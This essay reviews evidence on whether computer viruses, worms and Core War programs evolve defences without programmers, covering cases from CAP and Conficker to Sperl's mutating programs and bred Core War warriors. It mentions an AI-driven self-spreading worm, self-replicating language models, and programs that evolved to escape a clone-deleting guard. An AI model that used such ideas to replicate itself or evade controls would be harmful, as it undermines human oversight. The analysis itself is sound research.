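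Other viruses picked up code. Cebu copied every macro in a document, apparently because its programmer hadn't considered that some might not be part of the virus. When one customer installed Microsoft's tool against macro viruses, which was itself a set of macros, Cebu spread the tool through his documents. Later copies of Cebu inherited such additions, but Bontchev's account gives no evidence that the Microsoft tool helped Cebu persist.

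CAP is better evidence that accidental variation helped. A 14-year-old boy in Venezuela wrote it, and it spread around the world within weeks. He had it delete all other macros from a document first so that it wouldn't pick them up, but an oddity in Word's macro language still let it acquire macros from other viruses and carry them along. CAP needed only one particular macro to remain intact, along with any one of several others that triggered it. Most antivirus products had trouble removing such a variable virus for months, and Bontchev lists that delay among the reasons for its success.

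CAP's author designed it to add macros to suit different language versions of Word, so some of its variation was deliberate. The trouble it caused antivirus products came from its general looseness, which was there from the start. No particular macro that CAP acquired is known to have helped it, so there is no sign that selection built up a defence.

The clearest accidental benefit to a virus came from Microsoft. A test version of Word 97 was supposed to block macro viruses from older documents, but the block didn't work. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, someone probably used that version to open and save a document infected with the virus Wazzu. Word translated the virus into its new macro language along with the rest of the document, and the translated virus spread worldwide. Its copies inherited the change, which let Wazzu continue in a version of Word meant to exclude it. But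 the change was far from random, because Microsoft's programmers had built the translator to keep old macros working.

Chess thought that natural selection could act on macro viruses. He imagined one that displays a silly message whenever someone closes a document in March, which leads people to notice the virus and remove it. On one machine, a harmless macro with the same name happens to replace the one that shows the message. This silent version would outlast the original. The example is plausible but hypothetical, and Chess expected the most significant new viruses to be ones people wrote on purpose.

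### Viruses that combined with other programs

Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that interacted, in a process similar to sexual reproduction, to produce infections unlike either parent. He says the offspring were usually "sterile", meaning they could not reproduce. He cites documentation by John Norstad of Northwestern University.

Norstad's own description of the nVIR virus differs from Spafford's. The Hacker's Encyclopedia's *Virus Report nVIR* (1998) reproduces a version of it from May 1990. When someone ran a program infected with one strain on a system infected with the other, part of the system's strain replaced part of the program's strain. The offspring could infect a clean system, and their descendants were identical to them. Spafford may have meant a different pair of strains. If he meant these, Norstad's description deserves more weight because it is closer to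 the source and follows the offspring for more than one generation.

Norstad's hybrids therefore inherited their new combination of parts. But each behaved like one of its parents, and he reports no advantage in spreading. Selection can act on new combinations, but there is no evidence that it did so here.

Worms and viruses combined much more often. A virus that infects program files can also infect a worm's file, and the worm then carries the virus along when it copies itself to another machine. Crandall and colleagues cite the antivirus researcher Peter Szor, who found that worms often carried three or four viruses in this way. They describe most of these pairings as accidental, although the virus CTX's creator deliberately used a worm called Cholera to transport it.

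*Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender found 40,000 virus-worm hybrids in a collection of 10 million files, or one in 250. Botezatu thinks most of them arose by accident. The count doesn't measure how many computers the hybrids infected or how long they lasted.

The combination of worm and virus is heritable as long as the worm copies its infected file. It can help the virus, since some file viruses cannot travel between computers by themselves. Crandall and colleagues say that many well-known file viruses, including Chernobyl, became important only because e-mail worms carried them. Old viruses that had almost disappeared could become common again in the same way.

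Whether the worm benefits is less clear. The added virus changes the worm's file, so a scanner's signature for the worm may no longer match it, but the virus also gives scanners a second program to recognise. Botezatu imagines a case in which an antivirus program removes the virus and leaves the worm working but slightly altered, so that the scanner misses it afterwards. Neither account reports that such an altered worm outlasted the original.

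These hybrids gain abilities in a single step by joining two programs that people had written. The result can be a combination that neither author intended, and it may spread very well. But joining programs doesn't explain how the abilities themselves arose. For that, the hybrids would have to accumulate small, helpful changes over many generations.

### Conficker after its authors left

Conficker's developers made the improvements that appeared over its several versions. According to Asghari and colleagues, the worm first spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. In late December 2008 the developers released a second version that could also spread through USB devices and shared folders. Each infected machine tried to contact its controllers through 250 new web domains a day. When defenders began to register or block those domains in advance, the developers raised the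 number to 50,000 a day and added a way for infected machines to pass updates to one another.

In that history, the people controlling the worm adapted it in response to a threat. They released one more version in April 2009, which sold fake antivirus software, and later abandoned the worm. Asghari and colleagues could therefore study what happened to a large population of infected machines once attackers had stopped improving the code. They used connection records from February 2009 to September 2014 and concentrated on 62 countries.

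Infection levels in those years mainly reflected how quickly people cleaned or replaced their machines. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the wide variation between countries, while national centres for cleaning up infected computers had no visible effect. In June 2014 the antivirus company ESET still ranked Conficker as the world's sixth largest network of infected machines.

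Because the worm was much the same everywhere, any differences between countries in how long it lasted must be due mainly to the machines and the people who looked after them. The worm's authors had written in features, such as switching off Windows updates, that presumably slowed removal everywhere. But enough machines went unrepaired that the worm could survive for six years without acquiring new features.

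Spafford had predicted this kind of persistence in 1994. He said that even if people stopped writing viruses, those already established would keep spreading for many years from infected computers and old disks.

### When virus writers copy what works

Someone could object that accidental mutations are the wrong thing to look for. Human languages and technologies change because people copy, alter and discard them, and many researchers call this cultural evolution. Virus writers likewise copy routines that work and abandon those that fail. On this view, programmers are part of the evolutionary process, as mutation is in biology.

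Kephart and colleagues found that programmers often built new viruses from important parts of old ones, so a single signature could detect dozens of related viruses. Crandall and colleagues describe other people making small changes to a newly released worm and releasing it again. Cabir, the first mobile phone worm found in circulation, soon had versions labelled from A to Z and beyond. *MalTree* (2026) argues that mutation, selection and inheritance shape malicious software through this reuse of code, and proposes a method for building family trees from large collections of samples.

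A family tree can show that two viruses share code, but it may not show which came first. *MalTree* notes that earlier methods didn't check their trees against the dates when the programs appeared, so the trees may show only similarity rather than descent. Even a correctly dated tree wouldn't show whether the changes along its branches were errors or were made by a person.

The cultural account explains how a defence can improve over decades without anyone planning the whole sequence. One author writes a stealth routine, another adapts it to a new scanner, and a third combines it with a faster way of spreading. The later virus may have defences that the first author couldn't have foreseen. Lewontin's conditions can hold throughout, so this process can count as evolution in the literal sense.

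But the account doesn't establish that viruses would develop such defences if people stopped wanting them to. At each step, an author chose what to copy and what to change, usually to get past a known obstacle. Boudry and Friederich also note that borrowing between unrelated lines, which is common in culture, tangles the family tree and weakens natural selection as an explanation. Conficker's authors had produced its new defences. After they left, the worm kept copying itself, but the account by Asghari and colleagues includes no further versions.

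The boundary is less clear when authors don't understand what they copy. Someone might copy a virus, change only its message, and unknowingly keep a routine that hides it from a particular scanner. If versions with that routine spread more and other people copy them, the routine becomes common because it hides the virus, even though none of the later authors intended that. This would be another case of filtered design. A worm that used an AI model to rewrite itself could also make it harder to tell where new routines came from.

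## Experiments with viruses that change without a programmer

A virus can acquire a defence that nobody wrote only if useful changes arise without a programmer and later copies inherit them. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami argue in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011) that existing malicious software lacks such changes. They first presented the argument at a conference in 2008. They distinguish "cryptic" variation, which alters only how a program looks, from "functional" variation, which alters what it does. Polymorphic viruses have only cryptic variation, so a security program that recognises their behaviour can stop every copy.

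Iliopoulos and colleagues overstate the role of functional variation when they say that copies can't differ in reproductive success without it. One of their own examples suggests that they can. Random corruption altered a nonessential part of the virus CIH, changing only its appearance. The altered version replicated as before, but most scanners missed it. Its copies would inherit the new appearance, which could help the lineage last, at least until someone updated the scanners. Iliopoulos and colleagues don't report how far the altered version spread.

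Iliopoulos and colleagues think complex adaptations would be "an expected result rather than an improbability" if a virus could try out new functions and survive most of the attempts. For example, selection might favour copies that happen to resemble legitimate software, because antivirus companies dislike false alarms. They also concede that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology, and that evolving viruses might share features that scanners could detect.

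They base these expectations on biology and digital organisms, not on an experiment with computer viruses, and their estimate of the time needed is optimistic. One laboratory population of bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they suggest that computer viruses could reproduce for that many generations in weeks. Doing so in three weeks would take a new generation every minute or so, which is possible for a program copying itself within one machine. But an infected device in the Mozi network infects another only about once every two days, and at that rate 31,500 generations would take about 170 years.

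### Why errors usually break a program

Random errors are the simplest source of changes that nobody wrote, but they can destroy a lineage before a useful change appears. Suppose a program is 1,000 units long, copying introduces an average of one error per 1,000 units, and each working copy makes two more copies. If a share *f* of errors is fatal, the chance that a copy has no fatal error is *e*^(−*f*).

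When 90 percent of errors are fatal, about 41 percent of copies work. Each program makes two copies, so it leaves about 0.81 working copies on average. When only 30 percent of errors are fatal, about 74 percent of copies work, and each program leaves about 1.48. After ten generations, 1,000 programs would shrink to about 126 in the first case and grow to about 51,000 in the second.

| Errors that are fatal | Copies that work | Working copies left by each program | Copies that work and contain a change |
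|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 37% | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 41% | 0.81 | 4% |
| 69% | 50% | 1.00 | 13% |
| 30% | 74% | 1.48 | 37% |

A brittle program could avoid extinction by making fewer errors. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010) give the general rule in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, a study of treatments that kill biological viruses by raising their mutation rate. The highest sustainable number of errors per copy is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of copies each parent makes, divided by the share of errors that are harmful. If each parent makes two copies, the limit is about 0.77 errors per copy when 90 percent of errors are fatal and 2.3 when 30 percent are. If the brittle program averaged half an error per copy, each parent would leave an average of 1.28 working copies, and the population would grow. But only about 3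 percent of copies would both work and contain a change, so selection would have little variation to act on.

Estimates of how brittle real code is differ widely. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that 10 to 40 percent of changes should ideally be harmless for a population to evolve, but that x86, the machine language of ordinary PCs, tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of the code. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random changes to 22 programs and found that an average of 36.8 percent of the changes left a program still passing all its tests. For the least tolerant program, the figure was 21.2 percent.

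The two findings are compatible because the changes were of different sizes. Schulte and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or instructions, so each piece they moved was still valid code. An error in a single bit can turn an instruction into a different or invalid one. Weak tests explain some of the tolerance, but probably not most of it. Programs with very thorough tests still survived more than 20 percent of the changes, and when the researchers checked 35 surviving variants of a sorting program by hand, all 35 sorted correctly. *Software is Not Fragile* reports that, among simple source code changes that compiled, up to 89 percent produced programs that ran without error, although such programs can still give wrong answers.

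A harmless change may also become useful later. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each, without using the tests that would expose the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the bug. Similarly, a varied population of viruses might already include a few copies that a future scanner would miss.

### Programs that copied themselves with errors

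*Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2011) describes an attempt to get self-copying programs to evolve on an ordinary Windows computer. Sperl wrote a single ancestor by hand. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so he made each program introduce random errors into its offspring. To make more of these errors harmless, he used an intermediate language that borrowed ideas from Ray's Tierra and from Avida, a later system of digital organisms.

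The programs competed for processor time and disk space, and no score determined which ones stayed. Separate "guard" programs closed any that froze, crashed or ran for too long. Sperl acknowledges that the experiment had almost no natural selection, because most changes that weren't fatal made no difference.

One error did make a difference, by disabling the instruction that introduced errors. The programs with this error could no longer change, so all of their offspring worked, and they took over. After several hundred generations of the first long run, Sperl found that all the programs were identical.

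In the toy calculation, a program that copies itself perfectly leaves two working copies in each generation, while its brittle relatives leave 0.81 and its tolerant ones leave 1.48. If it started as one program in a thousand, it would be in the majority after about 8 generations among brittle relatives and about 23 among tolerant ones.

Sperl's clones are a clear example of selected persistence, and the feature that spread was the opposite of what the programmer wanted. But selection took only one step, and that step removed the variation needed for any more. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit in small, specialised language models that replicate inside an artificial environment. Selection made them better at replicating, while the parts it didn't act on drifted, including the part that introduces changes, and a lineage that comes to copy itself perfectly no longer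 evolves.

Sperl responded by adding a guard that found and deleted identical programs. He estimates that the next run lasted 400 to 600 generations. A sample of 100 descendants differed from the ancestor by an average of 192 changes, 153 of which appeared in every program in the sample. Descendants of a fairly recent common ancestor would share its changes whether or not they were useful, so the shared changes do not by themselves show selection. Of the two changes Sperl examined in detail, one had no effect and the other allowed three extra characters in the names of new files.

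He also estimated that 42 percent of errors in the intermediate language were harmless, compared with about 11 percent in the x86 code of an earlier program. The 42 percent figure depends on a number that doesn't match his own counts, which would give about 62 percent. Either way, the intermediate language seems to have been several times more tolerant of errors, although the x86 estimate comes from only ten changes.

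Sperl's later experiments, reported in *Imitation of Life* (2011), offer a rough check. Populations in which each program could make three copies reached the edge of extinction when 85 to 90 percent of copies contained at least one changed bit, or an average of about 1.9 to 2.3 errors per copy. The rule from O'Dea and colleagues implies that roughly half of these errors were fatal. The guards may also have killed some working programs, which would make the true fatal share lower.

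The closest thing to an evolved defence appeared in a 12-hour run. After about seven and a half hours, some programs could largely escape the guard that deleted clones, although nobody had written this ability or rewarded it with a score. Sperl takes this as a sign that such programs can get around controls very quickly.

But the escape happened once, and Sperl didn't analyse the altered code. A single lucky error might have been enough, as it was for the clones. Without tracing the escape through earlier generations, one can't tell whether selection built it from several useful changes. Sperl also didn't remove the guard to see whether the ability would decay.

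In *Flibi night* (2011), Peter Ferrie, a virus analyst at Microsoft, examined Flibi, a virus that used Sperl's design. Earlier viruses that varied their own behaviour had chosen among traits that a programmer supplied, so they couldn't produce new ones. Flibi could in principle produce new traits, but Ferrie found that its mutations were often lethal and concluded that its biggest challenge was "simply to survive". He expected random deletions to eventually strip it down to the minimum it needed to keep copying itself. He also thought a good general-purpose scanner could wipe it out before it changed beyond recognition.

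### Bagle variants bred to match a score

*Evolvable Malware* (Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which an algorithm selected which programs lasted. The researchers collected 15 variants of Bagle, a worm that spreads by e-mail, and described each as a list of features, such as the subject line of its messages and the date on which it stopped working. They built a starting population of 500 descriptions by choosing values at random from a library of Bagle features. They then ran 500 generations of a genetic algorithm, which scores candidates, keeps the better ones, and recombines and alters them.

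The score measured how closely a candidate resembled known Bagle worms. A candidate could stay in the population without copying itself, escaping a scanner or even running. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, average scores ended up between 0.79 and 0.96 against the five variants that guided the search, and between 0.42 and 0.61 against five that the researchers had held back.

Noreen and colleagues argue that evolution has occurred if the search produces held-back variants, since those variants never guided the search. But the library covered the features of the whole Bagle family, so the algorithm could reach a held-back variant by recombining parts that people had already written. It might find a combination that no programmer had tried, but it couldn't produce a new kind of defence.

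The researchers turned some of the evolved descriptions into programs and scanned them. AVG's antivirus software detected 99 percent of those that matched the variants used to guide the search. Symantec's detected 41 percent of the programs it scanned. The misses are weak evidence of evasion, because the researchers didn't run the undetected programs to check that they worked, and there is little reason for a scanner to flag a broken worm. The score also rewarded resemblance to known worms, which would probably be a disadvantage outside the laboratory because scanners look for it.

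A second study from the same year provides stronger evidence on this point. Noreen and colleagues evolved programs that infect other files, and a significant proportion of them worked. About 7 percent evaded commercial antivirus software. But selection would explain the evasion only if the search had kept earlier candidates because they evaded scanners.

Later work has used the method for defence. *Evolving malware variants as antigens for antivirus systems* (Murali, Thangavel and Velayutham, 2023) presents an algorithm that evolves malware variants for testing antivirus software, with the researchers choosing which traits to select for.

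### Spafford's guess about size

Spafford expected an evolving virus to be larger than an operating system, so he doubted that it could run on enough machines to evolve. Sperl's first ancestor was only about 6,000 bytes long, about one and a half times the size of the largest typical virus of Spafford's day. The ancestor he tested in the later experiments was 20,480 bytes long, about five times that size. Their descendants inherited changes in what they did as well as in how they looked, which is what Spafford meant by evolution. Spafford therefore greatly overestimated how large a virus must be to pass on changes in function.

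Spafford may still have been right that an evolving virus would have trouble spreading. Sperl's programs copied themselves within one directory, and his guards cleared away crashed programs and error messages. On somebody else's computer, the user would probably have noticed the stream of crashes and removed the virus. Neither Sperl nor Noreen and colleagues let programs spread between computers, so their experiments didn't test Spafford's doubt that an evolving virus would find enough hosts.

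AI could supply new behaviour without relying on random errors. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, Mogensen (2026) reports on a research prototype that learns as it spreads. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) writes that the AI makes decisions that human hackers have traditionally made, but that not all experts are alarmed. Changes that an AI model proposes to solve a particular problem should be fatal much less often than random ones, because they are made with something like a programmer's foresight.

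*Self-Replicating Language Models* distinguishes Darwinian evolution from "Lamarckian self-modification", in which a lineage inherits the changes it acquires. If a worm's copies inherited what earlier copies had learned, scanners would still determine which copies lasted. The result would resemble filtered design, with an AI model in the programmer's place.

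## Core War programs: written by hand, filtered by tournaments and bred by algorithms

Core War programs, called warriors, include examples of designed persistence, filtered design and selected persistence. They all run under similar rules in a simulated computer they cannot leave. Its circular memory usually has 8,000 addresses, each holding one instruction. Code and data share this memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code the same way it updates its own counters.

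A warrior can run in several places at once by splitting into separate processes, but the processes share its turns, so with 100 processes, each one runs a hundredth as often. A process ends when it reaches something the simulator can't execute, usually a line of data. A warrior loses when it has no processes left. If both warriors are still running at the time limit, they tie.

Warriors have to keep running because they lose if they stop. In Darwin, a forerunner of Core War that Douglas McIlroy invented at Bell Laboratories, the winner was instead the player with the most programs when time ran out. McIlroy wrote a program that no opponent could kill, but it won only a few games. Core War contests usually give three points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. In *The Garden*, a study of bred warriors, Andersen (2001) notes that this scoring helps to favour strategies that win over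 those that merely survive.

### Defences that programmers wrote

Imp is a single line, MOV 0 1, which copies the contents of its own address (0) to the next address (1). The copy runs next and does the same, so Imp moves through memory one address at a time. If it overwrites an opponent's code, a process that returns there executes Imp's line and becomes another Imp. That process still counts as the opponent's, so Imp often ties and hardly ever wins.

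MICE, Chip Wendell's tournament winner, has eight lines:

1. Hold a counter, which is zero between rounds of copying.
2. Set the counter to point to the program's last line.
3. Copy the line that the counter points to into the new site.
4. Reduce the counter by one, and return to line 3 unless it has reached zero.
5. Start a process in the new copy.
6. Change the address where the next copy will go.
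7. If the counter is still zero, return to line 2 and make another copy.
8. Hold the address for the next copy.

Lines 2 to 6 make MICE reproduce, and line 7 is a self-check that shuts down a damaged copy. The copying loop has just counted line 1 down to zero, so any other value there indicates damage. In that case, the process continues into line 8, which is data, and dies. Dewdney calls this a "suicide option".

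The tutorial *Replicator Warriors* describes a more selective version of the check. A replicator's own processes start at a known line and in a known number, whereas an enemy's process may enter at any line and adds to the count. The program lets processes that pass the check continue copying and ends the rest.

Dewdney's own entry, COMMANDO, destroyed approaching Imps. Two of its lines repeatedly wrote a zero into the address just above them, because an Imp can approach only from that side. Each time COMMANDO moved to a new site, it left those two lines running at the old one.

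David Jones, who helped Dewdney build the game, wrote a self-repairing warrior called Scanner. It kept two copies of its code and ran one of them. From time to time, the running copy compared the other with itself. If a line differed, it replaced that line and handed control to the repaired copy, which began checking the first. Scanner had to treat the running copy as correct, so damage there could spread to the other. It survived some attacks, but only if they came from the right direction. Other programmers padded their warriors with dummy instructions as decoys to mislead opponents that searched memory for code.

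These defences are plain examples of designed persistence, because each counters an attack that the programmer could describe in advance. Scanner also depends on parts working together, since comparing two copies achieves nothing unless another part of the program replaces the damaged line.

### Hills that keep the winners

Core War players also run standing tournaments called hills, to which an author can submit a warrior at any time. The new warrior fights every warrior already there and, if it scores well enough, replaces the lowest scorer. The hill never alters a warrior, so any improvement has to come from whoever submits the next one. When every entry is hand-written, this process is filtered design. The standard hills were close to that in 2001. Andersen reports that no purely evolved warrior was good enough for even the bottom place, although an algorithm had tuned some of the numbers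 in one hand-written entry.

The newsletter *Nano Warrior* (2008) reports on the "nano" hill, a miniature version with 80 addresses and warriors of at most five instructions. In November 2008, 17 of its 50 warriors had survived the last 131 successful challenges. If each newcomer had replaced a warrior at random, only three or four would have lasted that long, so the hill was a strong filter.

Whether a warrior stayed on the hill depended on which other warriors were there. *My First Corewar Book* compares the main strategies to the game of stone, scissors, paper. "Stones" scatter bombs through memory, "scissors" include scanners, which search for the enemy, and "paper" copies itself faster than a stone can destroy the copies. When paper fought scanners on the nano hill, paper averaged 193 points per 100 battles and scanners averaged 99.

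John Metcalf, a Core War programmer, explains in *Nano Warrior* that paper had always scored reasonably well there but had no opportunity to spread until scanners became common. Its later success came from frequency-dependent selection, as with the hidden virus. An unchanged warrior's chance of lasting could rise or fall depending on its neighbours.

Algorithms had bred 23 of the 50 warriors on the nano hill, so it didn't filter only human designs. German Labarga recounts in the same issue that programmers had trouble fitting the usual copying methods into five lines and eventually borrowed one from evolved warriors on larger hills. In that method, the loop that makes the copy ends by jumping to it. People wrote the resulting warriors, but the method that kept them running came from breeding. Someone who looked only at the finished code would probably credit the programmer with all of it.

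### Warriors bred from random code

A breeding program replaces the programmer with an algorithm that alters warriors, scores them and copies the better ones. Perry's *Core Wars Genetics* describes an early attempt, adapted from a paper of January 1991. Regehr (1998) presented the approach in a talk, *Using Genetic Algorithms to Evolve Core Warriors*. Andersen's system, the Garden, could handle a thousand warriors over hundreds of generations. *First Results from a New Corewar Evolver* (Metcalf, 2009) describes a much simpler program that Metcalf wrote in a few days. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to alter the warriors.

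| | Starting programs | Source of changes | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Random code | Random errors and the mixing of two parents | Wins and ties against known warriors |
| Andersen | Random code, sometimes with a few "split" instructions at the start | Random errors and the mixing of parents | Results against human-written warriors, other bred warriors, or both |
| Metcalf | Random code | Random errors only | Results against a standard set of nano warriors |
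| Kumar and colleagues | Programs written by a language model, later joined by earlier champions | A language model asked to improve a warrior | Staying alive, especially after opponents had died |

Perry bred his first warriors over only two generations and entered two of them in a tournament, where they finished second and third from last, ahead of one human-written program. He then bred three generations of 1,000 warriors each. Some, which he called hiders, had shrunk in effect to a single line that jumped to itself forever. Bombs that fell at uneven intervals often missed that one address, so hiders gained many ties. Others bombed memory blindly. One kind released Imps and had also acquired a guard that destroyed Imps, like the guard in COMMANDO. Three generations give selection little time to build anything step by step, so Perry may mostly have been finding lucky combinations in a large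 population.

Andersen's results give better evidence of gradual improvement. One of his evolved warriors bombed memory with a ten-instruction loop, of which only three instructions mattered. Twenty generations later, a descendant still contained recognisable lines from it, but the loop had moved closer to the start and the warrior bombed much faster. Both versions are available, their descent is known, and no programmer made the change. Under the four questions for recovering a feature's history, the change counts as selected persistence to the extent that bombing helped the warrior outlast its opponents.

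Selection could also produce a narrow specialist. Andersen bred warriors against Rave, an advanced hand-written scanner that beat nearly all his other warriors in 80 to 100 percent of battles. Starting from random code, he obtained one that won half its battles against Rave and tied another 30 percent. It had adapted to the length of Rave's code and bombed in a pattern that hit Rave quickly.

The same Rave specialist was mediocre on a more general test, the Wilkies benchmark, which pits a warrior against 12 strong human-written entries and gives a score between 0 and 300. It scored 57. Most decent hand-written warriors passed 100, which no evolved warrior had done by 2001. Andersen thought his evolved bombers would probably never develop Rave's method of searching. Successful warriors often have several parts that must fit together, and random changes are unlikely to produce such a combination.

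Breeding works best when only a few instructions have to work together. Metcalf's program ran for about four hours before its scores stopped rising, and one of its warriors, named plateau, entered the public nano hill. The first of plateau's five lines keeps starting new processes, the next three copy instructions around memory, and the last sends processes back to the copying lines. In 2008, the bred warriors on the nano hill averaged 144.3 points and the hand-written ones 143.7. The bred warriors had also lasted longer, surviving an average of 342 successful challenges, compared with 153 for the hand-written ones. One bred warrior, Muddy Mouse, had survived 2,275.

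The group behind Muddy Mouse, at the Polytechnic University of Turin, also succeeded on a larger hill, the SAL Tiny Hill, where their warrior White Noise became the first machine-made champion in August 2004. *Evolving Assembly Programs*, by Corno, Sanchez Sanchez and Squillero, reports that White Noise stayed champion for nine months and beat more than 70 human-written challengers, even though its source code was public. *On The Evolution of Corewar Warriors* (Corno, Sanchez and Squillero, 2004) introduced techniques including a new way for bred programs to migrate between populations, and reported that these outperformed an earlier approach.

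White Noise shows that a bred warrior can persist against opponents who are free to study it, but it is less clear how much of that persistence came from selection. Corno and colleagues' breeding program could absorb existing code, so some of White Noise's methods may have come from people.

A later experiment by the Turin group suggests that breeding can also rediscover human solutions. *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* (Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero, 2006) reports that the group's program reproduced the structure of the hill's then-current champion by itself, and also produced a self-modifying warrior with a completely new strategy.

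Evolved warriors later reached a full-sized hill too. corewar.info's *Corewar Evolver*, a list of breeding programs, credits Barkley Vowk's program with producing the first evolved warriors to enter the '94nop hill, and David Hillis's with producing the first to win a tournament. Andersen's 2001 verdict therefore didn't hold for long, though Kumar and colleagues still describe most of the older methods as effective only in small memories.

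### A language model in place of random errors

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025. They gave it a manual for Core War's programming language and some sample warriors, and instructed it to modify a program in ways that could improve its performance. They didn't give it the results of battles, which the algorithm used only to decide which of the model's programs to keep.

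Warriors earned points for as long as they survived. In a battle between two warriors, the researchers spread two points evenly over the available time, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points equally. If both lasted to the end, each got one point. If one died a quarter of the way through, it got 0.25 and the survivor got 1.75. A warrior could therefore raise its score by lasting longer or by killing its opponent sooner.

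To keep the search from settling too early on one kind of warrior, the algorithm sorted candidates by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. A new warrior competed for a place only with others of its type. When the researchers removed this sorting, the results got significantly worse, presumably because mediocre warriors of one type could be useful steps towards good ones of another.

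In their first experiment, they bred a warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 rounds of changes and no human code in the starting population. Of the human-written warriors, 89.1 percent lost to at least one bred warrior, and 96.3 percent lost to or tied with at least one. But the average bred warrior defeated or tied only 27.9 percent of them. Most were specialists, like Andersen's warrior against Rave.

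A single program that the model wrote without breeding defeated 1.7 percent on average, and sets of eight such programs together defeated 22.1 percent. Kumar and colleagues attribute the bred programs' large gain over those sets to evolution. However, breeding also gave the model far more than eight attempts, so this comparison can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of trying more often.

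In the second experiment, each of 96 runs began with a different human-written warrior as the opponent. The algorithm bred a warrior to defeat it, then another to defeat both, and so on. Kumar and colleagues named the method after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Warriors from later rounds did better on average against 317 human-written opponents. One defeated about 80 percent of these opponents and tied with another 4 percent.

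Warriors with many processes tended to score best, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every process to win. Among warriors with few processes, the better ones spread across more of the memory. Some warriors combined strategies, such as one that both copied itself and dropped bombs.

Warriors from different runs became more alike in how they performed against human opponents, but their code remained as varied. This convergence in performance was weak and appeared only when averaged over many runs. It still suggests that competition shaped what the warriors did, since a tendency of the language model would probably have made the code converge too. But all the runs used the same model and scoring, so they weren't fully independent.

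*Digital Red Queen* falls between filtered design and selected persistence. Gains accumulated over many rounds, and the model couldn't predict the battles in detail. But it had information about the game and examples of human methods, and its task was to improve each program, so its changes involved some foresight. At most, one can conclude that survival in battle improved because the algorithm selected surviving programs from variants that were already much better than random.

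### Whether scoring survival settles the result

All these experimenters rewarded warriors for staying alive or killing their opponents, and the warriors they got stayed alive. A critic could say that the choice of reward determined this result. If the experimenters had copied whichever warriors stopped first, the same algorithms would have bred programs that begin with a line of data and halt at once.

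Bred warriors can't be evidence that programs come to persist when nobody rewards persistence, because the experimenter chooses what to reward. In most of these systems, the algorithm copies the warriors between battles, so they don't reproduce by themselves. A warrior might survive every battle and still leave no descendants if the experimenter scored something other than survival.

The score did not specify how warriors should survive, so their strategies depended on their opponents. When Andersen's warriors had a limited set of instructions and competed only with one another, they often evolved only to repeat one harmless instruction. After 88 generations, the best of 100 warriors was completely stable and scored 4.5 on the Wilkies benchmark. Most opponents were equally passive, so survival alone brought a large gain and wins were rare. Passivity did badly against human-written warriors,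 and warriors bred against them developed sophisticated attacks with the same limited instructions.

Selection also produced resistance to mutation, a kind of persistence that nobody had scored. An archived newsgroup post, *mutation rates in evolutionary corewar*, reports that one programmer's evolved nano warriors kept coming out nearly identical. He found them unusually resistant to changes in their code. When he cut the mutation rate to about a seventh of its previous value, he began getting more varied warriors that scored better but reproduced poorly at the old rate.

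A small calculation shows how a worse fighter can win this way. Suppose two warriors are each five lines long. The strong one earns 1.5 times as many copies as the sturdy one, but any change ruins it, while only half of all changes ruin the sturdy one. If each line has a one in five chance of changing during copying, 33 percent of the strong warrior's copies still work, compared with 59 percent of the sturdy one's. Even with its 1.5-fold advantage, the strong warrior leaves only 0.49 working copies for every 0.59 from the sturdy one, so the sturdy lineage takes over. At a seventh of that mutation rate, the figures are 1.30 and 0.93, and the strong lineage wins.

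Resistance to mutation spread, although it was not part of the score, because the breeding program's copying errors threatened each lineage. The post is one person's informal report, but Andersen likewise found that random changes to his evolved warriors rarely stopped them at once and usually just lowered their scores. He suggests that resistance also evolves because opponents attack by changing code, so a warrior that tolerates changes may survive some attacks.

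*Implementation of a Genetic Algorithm to Simulate the Evolution of CoreWar Warriors* (Siddiquee and Surjadidjaja, 2016), a student project, also provides some evidence about what happens when selection weakens. Its algorithm usually carried the best warriors over into the next generation. When it carried over a random one instead, most warriors ended with a score of zero, even after 100 generations. This fits the expectation that copying errors destroy an evolved ability unless something removes the damaged copies, but it isn't a clean test, because the population may never have evolved the ability.

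### Coreworld: the same kind of memory with no score

*Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989), an early account of the work later known as Coreworld, describes a system based on Core War but without the game or the score. It kept Core War's ten instructions and a ring of memory, with 3,584 addresses. Each copied instruction had a chance of turning into a random one. New processes also appeared at random, so activity never stopped completely. Each address had a limited supply of computing resources, and the researchers could make the environment a "desert" or a "jungle" by changing how quickly the supply refilled.

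The researchers tried hand-written programs in this memory, both their own and others from Core War, and all of them died out after a number of generations that depended on the level of noise. Copies of one program, MICE, filled the memory at first, but as errors accumulated, more and more of them lost the ability to reproduce. A change to any of MICE's instructions could break it, and so could a stray process that started in the middle of its code. Its self-check didn't help, because Wendell had written it for a different kind of threat.

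Some broken copies of MICE turned into loops that copied a single instruction, filling stretches of memory with it. In some jungle runs, these stretches then produced a mixture of MOV, which copies instructions, and SPL, which starts new processes. The MOVs made more copies of both instructions, and the SPLs kept sending processes to both. After about 100,000 memory updates in one run, two large structures of this kind had formed, and MOV and SPL took up more than a third of all addresses.

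The MOV-SPL mixture lasted because when an error damaged one instruction, others nearby did the same job. Rasmussen and colleagues devised a rough measure of complexity that multiplied the number of interacting instructions, the number of different kinds minus one, and the share of possible disturbances that left the structure working. The mixture scored high. MICE scored close to zero because few disturbances left it working, and a trail of Imps scored exactly zero because it contains only one kind of instruction.

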